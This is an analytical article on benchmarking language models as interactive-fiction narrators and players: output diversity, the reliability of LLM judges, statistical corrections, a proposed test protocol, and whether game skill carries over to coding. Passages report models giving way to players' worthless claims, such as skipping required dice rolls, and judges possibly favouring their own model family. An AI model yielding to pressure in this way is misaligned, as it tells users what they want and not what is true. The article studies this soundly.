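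These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity between paired replies was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Answers to one request share a subject and a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the repetition.

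CriticaLLM's 200 plots shared a theme and a cast, which may explain why their average similarity was just above 0.7. Berlaimont and colleagues used different software to measure similarity, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. To show that the models repeat themselves more than human game masters do, they would need 200 plots by human game masters. ANIMASK did include a human comparison, and its models' replays resembled each other more than the original stories did.

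Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the most famous example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A revised version of their paper describes these more cautiously, as two regions that stand out in a plot. Of the new replies from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Replies varied less for time than for most of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried.

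The models' answers are still strikingly concentrated, but the rarer ones matter for anyone building a game because they show that the models can produce something else. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. Jiang and colleagues worry that such methods leave the work to users, but a game's developer can write the prompt once for every player.

### Ten storytellers at once

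*NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Zha and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that gives GPT-4o ten personas, each for a different genre, such as mystery, horror or comedy. Each persona separately proposes the next part of the story, and the user picks one proposal, edits it if necessary and has the model expand it into 800 to 1,000 words. Another model checks each proposal for contradictions. It moves doubtful ones down the list but doesn't delete them, in case the user wants one anyway.

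Fifty people used NarrativeLoom and an ordinary chatbot running the same model, for 20 minutes each. They rated both from 1 to 5. Four professional writers then judged a sample of 20 pairs of stories, with two writers judging each pair.

| | NarrativeLoom | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users: range of possibilities | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Users: novelty | 4.20 | 3.94 |
| Users: coherence | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Experts: creativity, out of 14 | 9.72 | 5.00 |
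| Average length in words | 3,803 | 1,908 |

The experts preferred the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 comparisons. The users' ratings were much closer, and only the difference in the range of possibilities was statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that users found the stories more novel or less coherent.

The experts may have preferred NarrativeLoom's stories largely because they were twice as long, which left more room for the developed characters and detailed settings that the experts were scoring. The software also required long scenes, and the study excluded anyone who completed fewer than two of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ten personas from the effect of length. Telling the chatbot to write scenes of the same length would make the comparison fairer.

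It also didn't test whether different users ended up with similar stories. Users rated how many directions they were offered within one story, but the mystery persona might offer everybody the same missing letter. Choosing between personas would still add variety. If each persona always made the same proposal in the same situation, two users who picked at random would make the same first two choices only once in a hundred times. Real users have favourites, so the chance would be higher. To measure how similar the stories are, the researchers could give 50 people the same opening and compare their finished stories with 50 from the chatbot.

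An automated game master can't use this method unchanged, because Ines's player would spoil the mystery by reading ten versions of what happens next. The software could instead roll a die to choose the persona. That would keep much of the variety, but it would also use proposals a person would have rejected.

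## How can play be scored reliably?

The experiments so far score play in four ways. Some use a program to compare the model's output with exact rules or numbers. Some use a language model to check each reply against a written record of the facts, and others use one to rate qualities such as how interesting a scene is. A language model that does either job is called an LLM judge. The remaining experiments ask people who have played or watched the game to judge it.

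Each method would score the scene at the country inn differently. In that scene, Ines got through a locked cellar door without a key, and the model then described an empty room.

| Kind of scoring | The door that opens without a key | The empty cellar | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Fails it, if the game stores the door as locked and the model reports it open | Passes it | Anything that isn't a command, a number or a rule |
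| LLM judge with a record | Fails it, if the record mentions the lock and the judge notices | Passes it, since nothing contradicts the record | Facts missing from the record |
| LLM judge giving marks | May like the cold air and the smell of apples | May call it dull | Whether a player would agree |
| Players or audience | May notice, or may just be glad to get in | Will probably be bored | Many contradictions, especially small ones |

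Program checks are the most dependable method where they apply, because they always give the same result for the same transcript. A program can look up whether the captain's trust has reached 75, but not whether returning his ring was a clever way to earn it. Only people can report whether they enjoyed the game and felt that their choices mattered, but they differ in taste and overlook a lot. Most of the newer tests rely on LLM judges because they are cheap and can read prose, but the judges' mistakes can change which model ranks first.

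### Agreement beyond chance

One way to test a judge is to have a second judge label the same turns and count how often they agree. That percentage can be misleading. Suppose two judges read 100 of Ines's lines and decide whether each one asks directly about the key. Each judge says yes to ten lines, but only two of those lines are the same. Both also say no to 82 lines, so they agree 84% of the time.

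Two judges who said yes to a random tenth of the lines without reading them would agree almost as often: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These two judges agree on 84% of the lines, but that is little better than chance, so they share almost no understanding of what counts as a direct question.

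### A judge that changed the ranking

CrucibleBench, the text world where a model has to win over the captain of the Watch, gives each run a score from 1 to 5. The score combines four dimensions: goal pursuit, social adaptation, world grounding and strategic sophistication. Two of the four depend on an LLM judge that classifies what the player says to the characters.

When the researchers compared this judge with a second one, kappa was 0.04. Agreement ranged from 21.7% to 84.8%, depending on which model was playing. As the example of the key shows, even the higher figure could be close to chance if nearly all of that model's lines deserved the same label. The lower figure is a clearer problem, because the judges disagreed on nearly four in five of that model's lines. No people labelled the dialogue, so it is unclear which judge was wrong.

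The researchers then recalculated the scores without the two dimensions that used the judge. The table gives each model's score, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | All four dimensions | Without the judge's two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.07 (1) | 3.88 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.93 (2) | 3.93 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.91 (3) | 3.71 (9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.89 (4) | 4.04 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.88 (5=) | 3.91 (4) |
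| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.88 (5=) | 3.80 (7) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.85 (7) | 4.00 (2) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 3.81 (8) | 3.81 (6) |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3.72 (9) | 3.73 (8) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.69 (10) | 3.44 (12) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.61 (11) | 3.60 (11) |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 (12) | 3.61 (10) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.93 (13) | 2.01 (13) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth and GPT-5.4 fell from first to fifth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to first. According to CrucibleBench, six of the changes in rank were too large to come from the choice of scenarios. But the scores are so close that a small change moves a model several places. GPT-5.4 dropped four places when its score fell by 0.19 points, and the top eight models' margins of error overlap substantially.

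CrucibleBench treats the new ranking as evidence of a problem with the judge. This is only partly justified, because removing two dimensions also removes whatever they were meant to measure. A model that was good at adapting to people would drop in the ranking even if the judge had been perfect. A more direct test would keep all four dimensions and replace the first judge's labels with the second judge's. For now, the very low kappa is stronger evidence against the judge than the new ranking is.

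Gemini 3.1 Pro fell furthest without the judge, which belongs to the same model family. Bias towards that family could explain Gemini's fall, but not those of GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3.

### Why the most successful player came fifth

GPT-5.4 achieved its objective in 68% of runs, but in the ranking without the judge it came behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (24%) and DeepSeek R1 (22%).

This is possible because the score also depends on how a model plays. A model can explore sensibly, remember where everyone is and still never get the captain's recommendation. GPT-5.4 must have scored higher on the two dimensions the researchers removed than on the rest, since its average fell without them. If those dimensions measured real skill at dealing with people, the new ranking leaves out much of what made GPT-5.4 successful.

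The success rate also depends on the judge. The judge's labels help determine how much a character's trust rises or falls, so a model whose style the judge favors may win the captain over more easily. Removing two dimensions from the score doesn't remove the judge's influence on the game itself.

The success rate is still the best available measure of which model achieves its goals with the characters. The 1-to-5 scores would be more useful if they predicted something else, such as how often a model succeeds in worlds it hasn't played before. Until somebody tests that, there is little reason to prefer either ranking.

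### What NCP-Bench's correlations measure

In NCP-Bench, the test based on film plots, an LLM judge has the narrower job of comparing each reply with a list of facts and commitments. To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Ma and colleagues tried three different judges, with GPT-4o-mini as the narrator each time. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a broken commitment | Runs that ignored the player | Runs without a conflict | Plot completed | Commitments met |
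|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60 | 26 | 13 | 5 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 32 | 11 | 5 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 41 | 15 | 0 | 7.7 | 11.2 |

They report correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the judges and conclude that their overall results don't depend on which judge they used. However, there was only one narrator, so these correlations can't compare rankings of narrators. The correlations appear to compare the rows of this table, since calculating them that way gives 0.986, 0.957 and 0.985, very close to the published 0.987, 0.963 and 0.986.

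A high correlation between two judges' rows means only that the same columns have large numbers in both. Fact conflicts are common and conflict-free runs are rare whichever judge is used, so two rows can correlate highly even if the judges' numbers differ. If one judge's numbers were all double another's, the correlation would be 1.

The same calculation gives an equally high correlation, 0.97, between the published figures for two very different narrators, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-Fast, under the main judge. This covers the five measures available for both, and GPT-4o-mini lasted about three times as many turns as Grok-4.1-Fast. A high correlation therefore can't show that different judges would rank these two narrators in the same order.

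The share of runs with a broken commitment rose from 26% to 41% when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. That 15-point rise is larger than the gap between the best and fourth-best of the six narrators (24% and 33% under the main judge). The ranking would hold if GPT-5.2 were equally strict with every narrator, but nobody has tested this. To do so, Ma and colleagues would need at least two judges to mark all six narrators.

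The judge's findings affect what the narrator sees and when a run ends, so each judge produced its own set of games, and some of the differences between them are probably chance. Having every judge score the same saved transcripts would make the comparison between judges cleaner. The design does prevent the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from favouring models from its own developer, because none of the six narrators comes from Google.

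### The contradictions nobody flagged

A judge can raise a false alarm or miss a real contradiction. Ma and colleagues mainly guarded against false alarms, by checking every conflict a second time and having experts review a sample of 100 results. The experts disputed four, all borderline cases about whether a fact had changed or what a character knew. The true rate of disputed results is probably between 2% and 10%, which is good for a task like this.

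They don't report how many conflicts the judge missed. The second check can't find any, because it looks only at replies the judge has already flagged. Reviewing how runs ended doesn't help much either, since a missed contradiction lets the story continue. To count them, someone would have to read the turns the judge passed.

Scores could be much too high if the judge misses conflicts. If it missed half of them, and every film were equally risky, only about 18% (0.42²) of GPT-5.2's runs would really be free of conflicts after 20 turns, not 42%. The ranking could also change if the judge missed a larger share of some models' conflicts than of others'.

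Li and colleagues show how to measure the number of errors a judge misses. They had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate contradictions, then ran their automatic checker on the stories. It found 550 of the contradictions, and 88% of the errors it reported matched planted ones. Two professional writers who read the same stories found only 171. They had two days for all 200 stories and earned a dollar per story, so more careful readers would surely do better. Still, asking a few people to read transcripts is evidently not enough to find what a judge has missed.

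If the checker also misses 45% of the contradictions that models make by accident, its counts for ordinary stories are too low. It detected one contradiction for every eleven GPT-5 stories, but the true rate would be about one for every seven, after correcting for both misses and false alarms.

False alarms are also more of a problem in ordinary stories. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a study of memory for long-form writing, people checked an automatic judge's findings on 36 stories. The judge correctly identified four kinds of error, raised four false alarms and missed one error. Half of its findings were wrong, compared with 12% in Li and colleagues' test. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues' stories each had five planted errors. When real errors are rarer, a few false alarms make up a larger share of the findings. Some of the false alarms may also have been real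 errors that the checkers overlooked.

Once researchers know both error rates, they can correct a judge's score. Let p be the share of turns that the judge flags, s the share of real contradictions it catches, and f the share of sound turns it wrongly flags. The true share of turns with a contradiction is

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge gives two narrators the same raw score, flagging 10% of each one's turns as contradictions, and wrongly flags 2% of sound turns for both. If it catches 55% of the first narrator's real contradictions, that narrator's true contradiction rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.55 − 0.02), or about 15%. If it catches 80% of the second narrator's, perhaps because that narrator writes more plainly, the true rate is 0.08 / 0.78, or about 10%.

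*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction, which uses a sample that people have also labelled, and explains how to calculate its margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers shouldn't use one set of error rates for every model without justifying it.

### Marks for quality

It is harder to tell a judge how to rate a scene's interest than how to find contradictions, which at least have a definition. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the games in RPGBench, their test with numerical game states, then asked people to score 20 of them on the same qualities.

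People gave all eight models similar marks for interest, from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's marks ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, with the lowest going to Llama 3.1 70B, which people rated 0.82. The human raters didn't agree closely with each other either. Their rankings of the models for interest had an agreement of 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The agreement between GPT-4o's rankings and theirs was 0.11. The human raters differed partly because of taste; one who disliked combat consistently gave low marks to games with a lot of fighting.

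Yu and colleagues conclude that program checks are a stable basis for comparing models, whereas quality marks vary a lot. The checks also separated the models much more clearly, with the share of error-free rounds ranging from 11% to 77%.

But even with a stable marking method, scores can vary because the model may play differently next time. When Yu and colleagues raised the randomness of GPT-4o's word choices in two steps, its share of rounds without an error went from 69% to 63% and then 64%. These changes are small compared with the differences between most of the models, but they would matter for two models only a few points apart.

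Judges of quality also have known biases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own writing. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 repeatedly judged answers to the same 496 prompts under eight versions of its instructions, and only 26% of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs. An average over hundreds of prompts is much steadier than a single verdict, but a test with 20 games has fewer verdicts to average.

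### Does a second judge help?

The best recent evidence on how changing the judge affects rankings comes from ordinary chatbot answers, not games. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They had five current models judge the same answers, then compared each judge's ranking of nine chatbots with the voters' ranking.

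Nine chatbots make 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 2 pairs differently from the voters, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ordered 6 differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 18. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its performance. The larger Claude models may have given accuracy more weight than the voters did, so a ranking that differs from the voters' isn't necessarily worse.

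A second judge helped expose a bad one. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs for which the voters had a clear favourite, and only 7 of those verdicts matched the voters'. When Han and Kim kept only the verdicts that another company's judge shared, 7 out of 8 matched, but 15 of the 23 pairs no longer had a verdict. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong. Someone without any human votes couldn't detect a shared error like this.

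Choosing a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution, although bias varies between judges. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the two larger Claude judges ranked it fourth. But Claude Haiku marked Anthropic's models lower than the voters did. Gemini Flash-Lite favoured Google's and OpenAI's models and marked Anthropic's down. CrucibleBench's judge is also a Gemini model, and a similar bias could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose when the dimensions it scored were removed. That bias wouldn't explain why Mistral fell, because Gemini Flash-Lite also marked Mistral's models down.

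### Fourteen adventures out of fifteen

D20 Bench avoids all these problems by using only program checks, but it has too few adventure runs to rank most of its models. The best model, Grok 4.7, finished 14 of 15 runs cleanly, and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, finished 8.

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of runs. For 14 out of 15 it gives a range of 81% to 106%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With z = 1.96, it is

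[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Grok, p = 0.933 and n = 15, so the range is 70% to 99%. For Claude Haiku, p = 0.533 and the range is 30% to 75%.

The two ranges overlap slightly, but if the models were equally good, a gap of six or more runs would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Grok is better, though weaker than the 3.5% suggests, because the best and worst of nine equally good models would still score some distance apart. If the true rates were 93% for Grok and 87% for the runners-up, D20 Bench would need nearly 400 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling them apart.

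Its 15 runs aren't independent either, because they consist of five adventures played three times each. A model that can't handle the surrender in the warehouse will probably fail that adventure every time. If each scenario is played m times and the results of those repeats have a correlation of ρ, then N runs are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, D20 Bench's 15 runs are worth 7.5. The same formula shows how to spend a larger budget. A hundred runs would be worth about 10 if they covered 5 adventures 20 times each, but about 67 if they covered 50 adventures twice.

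More runs needn't cost much when software or another model plays the other side. CrucibleBench's 650 runs cost about $100, and Han and Kim paid about $157 for more than 50,000 verdicts. Writing 50 good adventures would probably cost the most.

### A protocol for testing a game master

The following design, for a model that narrates, would avoid most of these problems. A test of players could use the same steps with the roles reversed.

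1. Start with a fixed partner, a short script that makes the same moves against every model from the same saved position. Ines could try the cellar door, search the kitchen, claim to have found the key and then simply wait. The script has to be short because the stories soon diverge, and a move that makes sense in one may make none in another.

2. Add free partners who can respond to what the narrator invents. Some should be people, and others should be models from more than one company. Each person should play with several narrators, in random order and without knowing which is which, so that one player's dislike of combat doesn't count against only one model.

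3. Use many scenarios and play each at least twice. Every run should last the same number of turns, even after a contradiction. The software can correct the record and let the story go on, so that a narrator that fails on turn 3 still has to deal with the later scenes.

4. Use program checks wherever there is a definite answer, and save the transcripts for everything else. Two judges from different companies, neither with a model in the test, should mark the same transcripts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing results under more than one. In that study, 12 expected orderings of pairs of models held up under the main judge, but only 8 held up under every judge. The report should give the ranking under each judge, and the kappa between them for each narrator separately.

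5. Have people check both kinds of error for every narrator. For false alarms, they can review about 100 flagged turns. For misses, they should read a random sample of turns that passed, with the record of facts beside them. If they find no contradictions in 300 such turns, the true rate among those turns is probably below 1%. Planted contradictions, mixed in without warning, would show how many the readers and the judges overlook.

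6. Get several opinions on borderline cases. Evaluators usually merge people's ratings into one correct answer, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine cases where the criteria don't settle on one. A self-destruct system that asks for confirmation may be a fair obstacle to one player and a brush-off to another. More raters per turn means fewer turns for the same money, a trade-off that Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, offer a method for optimising.

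7. Publish separate scores for coherence, responsiveness and initiative, each with a margin of error. Coherence can be the number of confirmed contradictions per 1,000 turns. Responsiveness is the share of the player's actions that the narrator acknowledges and resolves, including those it has good reason to block. For initiative, the script's waiting turns are useful, because the player contributes nothing. The score is how often the narrator then gives the player something new to act on or decide. An average would give the same mark to a dragon in the cellar and to an empty room, although a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

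## Do results in games carry over to other work?

A reliable score for game masters would be enough for someone building a game. Researchers usually also hope that a model's play will show how it would behave as a programmer, a tutor or a customer-service agent. Models fail in similar ways in some other jobs, but no experiment so far has shown that a score in an improvised game predicts how well a model will do at anything else.

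Ma and colleagues argue for the connection between games and other work with an example from programming. When a coding agent, a model that edits and runs a program's files by itself, adds a feature, it must not break one it built earlier, just as a narrator must not forget that a door is locked. They see the same problem in long conversations, teaching systems and groups of models working together.

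However, they offer a shared description of the task without a shared way to measure it. Each field would have to define its own facts, commitments and violations, so GPT-5.2's results as a narrator do not predict how well it would program. CrucibleBench compares a model that keeps repeating itself when talking to the captain of the Watch with a support agent that does the same with a customer, but it also states that its results are not yet "predictive of real-world agent deployment outcomes".

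### Do the same models do well elsewhere?

If games measure a general ability, models that are good at them should also be good at other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models, all now superseded, on five video games and 20 other tests. Models that did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also tended to do well at mathematics and coding. Those that did well at *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game about finding lies in testimony, tended to do well on a language test.

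Eight models are too few to establish much. With so few, a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) has to reach about 0.74 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Five games and 20 tests also make 100 correlations, so about five would reach that threshold by chance. Strong models do better at nearly everything, so a correlation may reflect only general ability.

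The newer evidence comes from even fewer models. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models on 14 short dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden ones or negotiating how to divide some items. For five models, game scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 0.40 with GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web and is the closest of the three to long independent work. But two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in six, so these figures can't settle whether results in games carry over to other work.

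### Does practice at games help with anything else?

Training provides a more direct test. If a model practises only games and then gets better at something else, the two must have some skill in common. Researchers have tried this with small models and several kinds of game:

- *lmgame-Bench* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a simplified Sokoban.
- Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters.
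- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used only logic puzzles to train a 7-billion-parameter model.
- Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on dialogue games like those that Hakimov and colleagues used.

The table gives scores out of 100.

| Practised on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 |
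| Sokoban | School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Sokoban | Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Grid games | Reasoning problems | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| Grid games | Competition mathematics | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Grid games | Fixing real software | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Olympiad mathematics, best of 32 tries | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| Dialogue games | Static benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Dialogue games | Unfamiliar dialogue games | 3.7 | 7.9 |

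The clearest gain from training on grid games was on 3,100 reasoning problems, and it extended to problems that were not games. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner, since the untrained model ran out of space in 23% of its answers and the trained one in 7%. Training on games also beat training on mathematics by 1.2 points, but training on mathematics did better when the models had less room to answer.

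The results for software are less encouraging. On 500 real programming problems, the model trained on grid games scored 2.4 points lower, with a margin of error from 4.8 points lower to no change. On another 576, it scored 0.9 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Each kind of training was run only once, so a second run might give different results.

Li's experiment is the closest to improvised play, and it shows that practice can carry over very little, even from one dialogue game to another. The model's score on familiar games rose from 10.7 to 38.9. Its score on unfamiliar games stayed low, and over 80% of the improvement there came from variants of Wordle, a word-guessing game the model had practised. Of the 11 final entries in the competition Li entered, the four that started from the same small model all improved on unfamiliar games, by 4 to 12 points. The seven that started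 from larger models all got worse at them, perhaps because those models already had some general skill at games and became more specialised.

Carry-over between games also depends on which games are involved. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that, for some games, training on other games improved performance more than training on the game itself. Training on games about exploring a space improved performance on other games the most.

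So small models can learn something useful from games, but this doesn't make a game score a good predictor of performance on other work. A person might get better at arithmetic by keeping score at darts, but their darts score would still be a poor guide to their arithmetic. None of these experiments trained a model to narrate an open-ended story.

### Twenty turns and twenty requests

The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet the best narrator in NCP-Bench made a disqualifying mistake within 20 turns in more than half of its stories. If the two jobs need the same ability, these results seem to contradict each other.

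Much of the contradiction disappears when a programming test looks more like a story. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) took 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation, so it could see its earlier work only in the files. Hidden tests checked the project after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

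Ten models took part, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They completed about 95% of single requests, but only 51% of chains ended with the whole project working. Every request worked the first time, without breaking anything earlier, in only 39% of chains. This last figure is the fairest comparison with NCP-Bench, because a run there ends at the first conflict. GPT-5.2 reached 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its stories. If the risk were the same at every step, about 4.6% of the chains still intact would fail at each request (1 − 0.39^(1/20) ≈ 0.046), compared with about 4.2% of GPT-5.2's intact stories at each turn.

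These figures are so close partly by coincidence. A request involves far more work than a 150-word reply, and the two tests have no model in common. But the calculation shows how a success rate that looks excellent for single tasks can still lead to failure in most runs of 20.

The evidence also supports the comparison with the locked door. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke something that had worked, usually a feature the agent had built itself. *SWE-CI* (2026) also reports that models struggle to avoid this when they maintain a program over many rounds.

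A day-long software task differs from a game because it is usually a single request. The agent can try something, run it, see an error and start again before anyone judges the result. Cuadron and Gupta's agents typically called the model between 9 and 37 times per request. NCP-Bench's narrators had one chance to write each reply before the player saw it.

### Why software might be easier to keep consistent

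A model might keep a program consistent for longer than a story, probably because software has files and tests that preserve its state, the models narrating the stories were older, and fiction rewards agreeing with the player.

The evidence is strongest for files and tests. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the same task twice, once on code by human developers and once on code that the agents had already changed. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on the code they had changed. The gap disappeared when that code still passed all the earlier tests.

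Files alone are not enough, because they preserve mistakes too. When agents started from code that had already failed an earlier test, only 1.9% of their attempts passed every test. The agents could not see those tests, so they had no sign that there was a mistake to fix.

Agents are also bad at finding such mistakes on their own. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling them only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. NCP-Bench's narrators could read the ledger of facts, but they were never told when a reply had failed a check. Telling them, and letting them rewrite the reply before the player saw it, would show how much of their trouble comes from lacking that feedback.

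The **age of the narrators** probably matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) completed 39% of the same programming chains, compared with 62% for Opus 5 (July) and 67% for Opus 5.5 (September). Progress is not always steady, though. In *TensorBench* (2026), 28% of the changes by Codex 5.3 broke an existing test, compared with 37% for Codex 5.4 and 24% for Codex 5.5. Among NCP-Bench's narrators, GPT-4o-mini outlasted four much newer models. Newer narrators would probably do better, but age can't be the whole explanation, because even Opus 5.5 failed to complete a third of its chains.

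There is also good evidence that models **give way to players**. They skipped required dice rolls in Call of Cthulhu when players gave worthless reasons, and in NCP-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's risk of a conflict per turn fell by more than half when the player cooperated. In the programming tests, every request was possible, because the developers' own changes had satisfied all of them, and nobody insisted that a missing feature already existed. Difficult players therefore explain part of the gap between models' results as narrators and as programmers.

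That doesn't show that fiction itself is to blame, since a user could also pressure a coding agent. But agreeing has different consequences in the two jobs. If a coding agent agrees with a user who insists that a broken feature works, the test will still fail, whereas a narrator who agrees that there is a bazooka in the bag makes it true in the game.

### Games that the model may have read about

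A high score in an old game may partly reflect memorization. Walkthroughs of *Zork* and similar games have been online for decades, so they are probably in models' training data. Even so, no model in TextQuests finished a game without hints in 2025, but a newer model might have memorized more.

*lmgame-Bench* tested for memorization in *Ace Attorney*, since fans have published transcripts of the whole game. Models whose answers more closely resembled the transcripts tended to score higher. The researchers then disguised the names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. The connection disappeared, and the ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning. This suggests that memory had helped but doesn't prove it, because a model that finds a lie in the game by itself will describe it in much the same words as a fan would, and because the researchers made all three changes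 at once.

Memory can also lower a score, as it may have done when the narrator of *Toy Story* mentioned Buzz Lightyear too early.

ANIMASK avoided testing models on stories they had trained on by using magazine stories from 2026 and unpublished scripts. Later models may train on the magazine stories, however. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, which protects against memorised solutions for longer, although a model may still have read general advice on how to play.

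Programming tests have the same weakness. Three of the Claude models that Cuadron and Gupta tested could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. They didn't complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

### Would the model do the same outside the story?

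A model may also behave differently when its task is a game. A narrator who lets Ines have a key she never found harms nobody and may be giving the player what they want. The same model, handling bookings for a real hotel, might refuse to give out another guest's door code however often someone asked. The game would then make the model look less dependable than it is. It could also make the model look more dependable than it is, if the model plays a stubborn innkeeper well but gives in to real customers.

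ANIMASK provides some evidence that a model's habits persist in fiction. When a persona called for a transgression such as force or deception, the characters usually committed it, but about one time in five they chose something milder, which may reflect the model's own caution. Even when Zhang and colleagues removed the persona, the prompt still told the model it was a character, so their results can't show what it would have done outside fiction. They also cite earlier studies in which a model's stated beliefs did not determine its behavior in a role, so asking the model what it would do is unlikely to settle the matter.

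A direct test would give the model the same choice in a game and in a work task. In the game, Ines tells the innkeeper that she is a guest's sister and needs the key to his room. In the work task, a customer tells the same story to the model acting as a hotel's booking assistant, with the same facts, rules and tools. Repeating this with many different choices would show whether the model gives in more often in the game. The hotel would still be simulated, though, and a model that noticed might treat it as another story.
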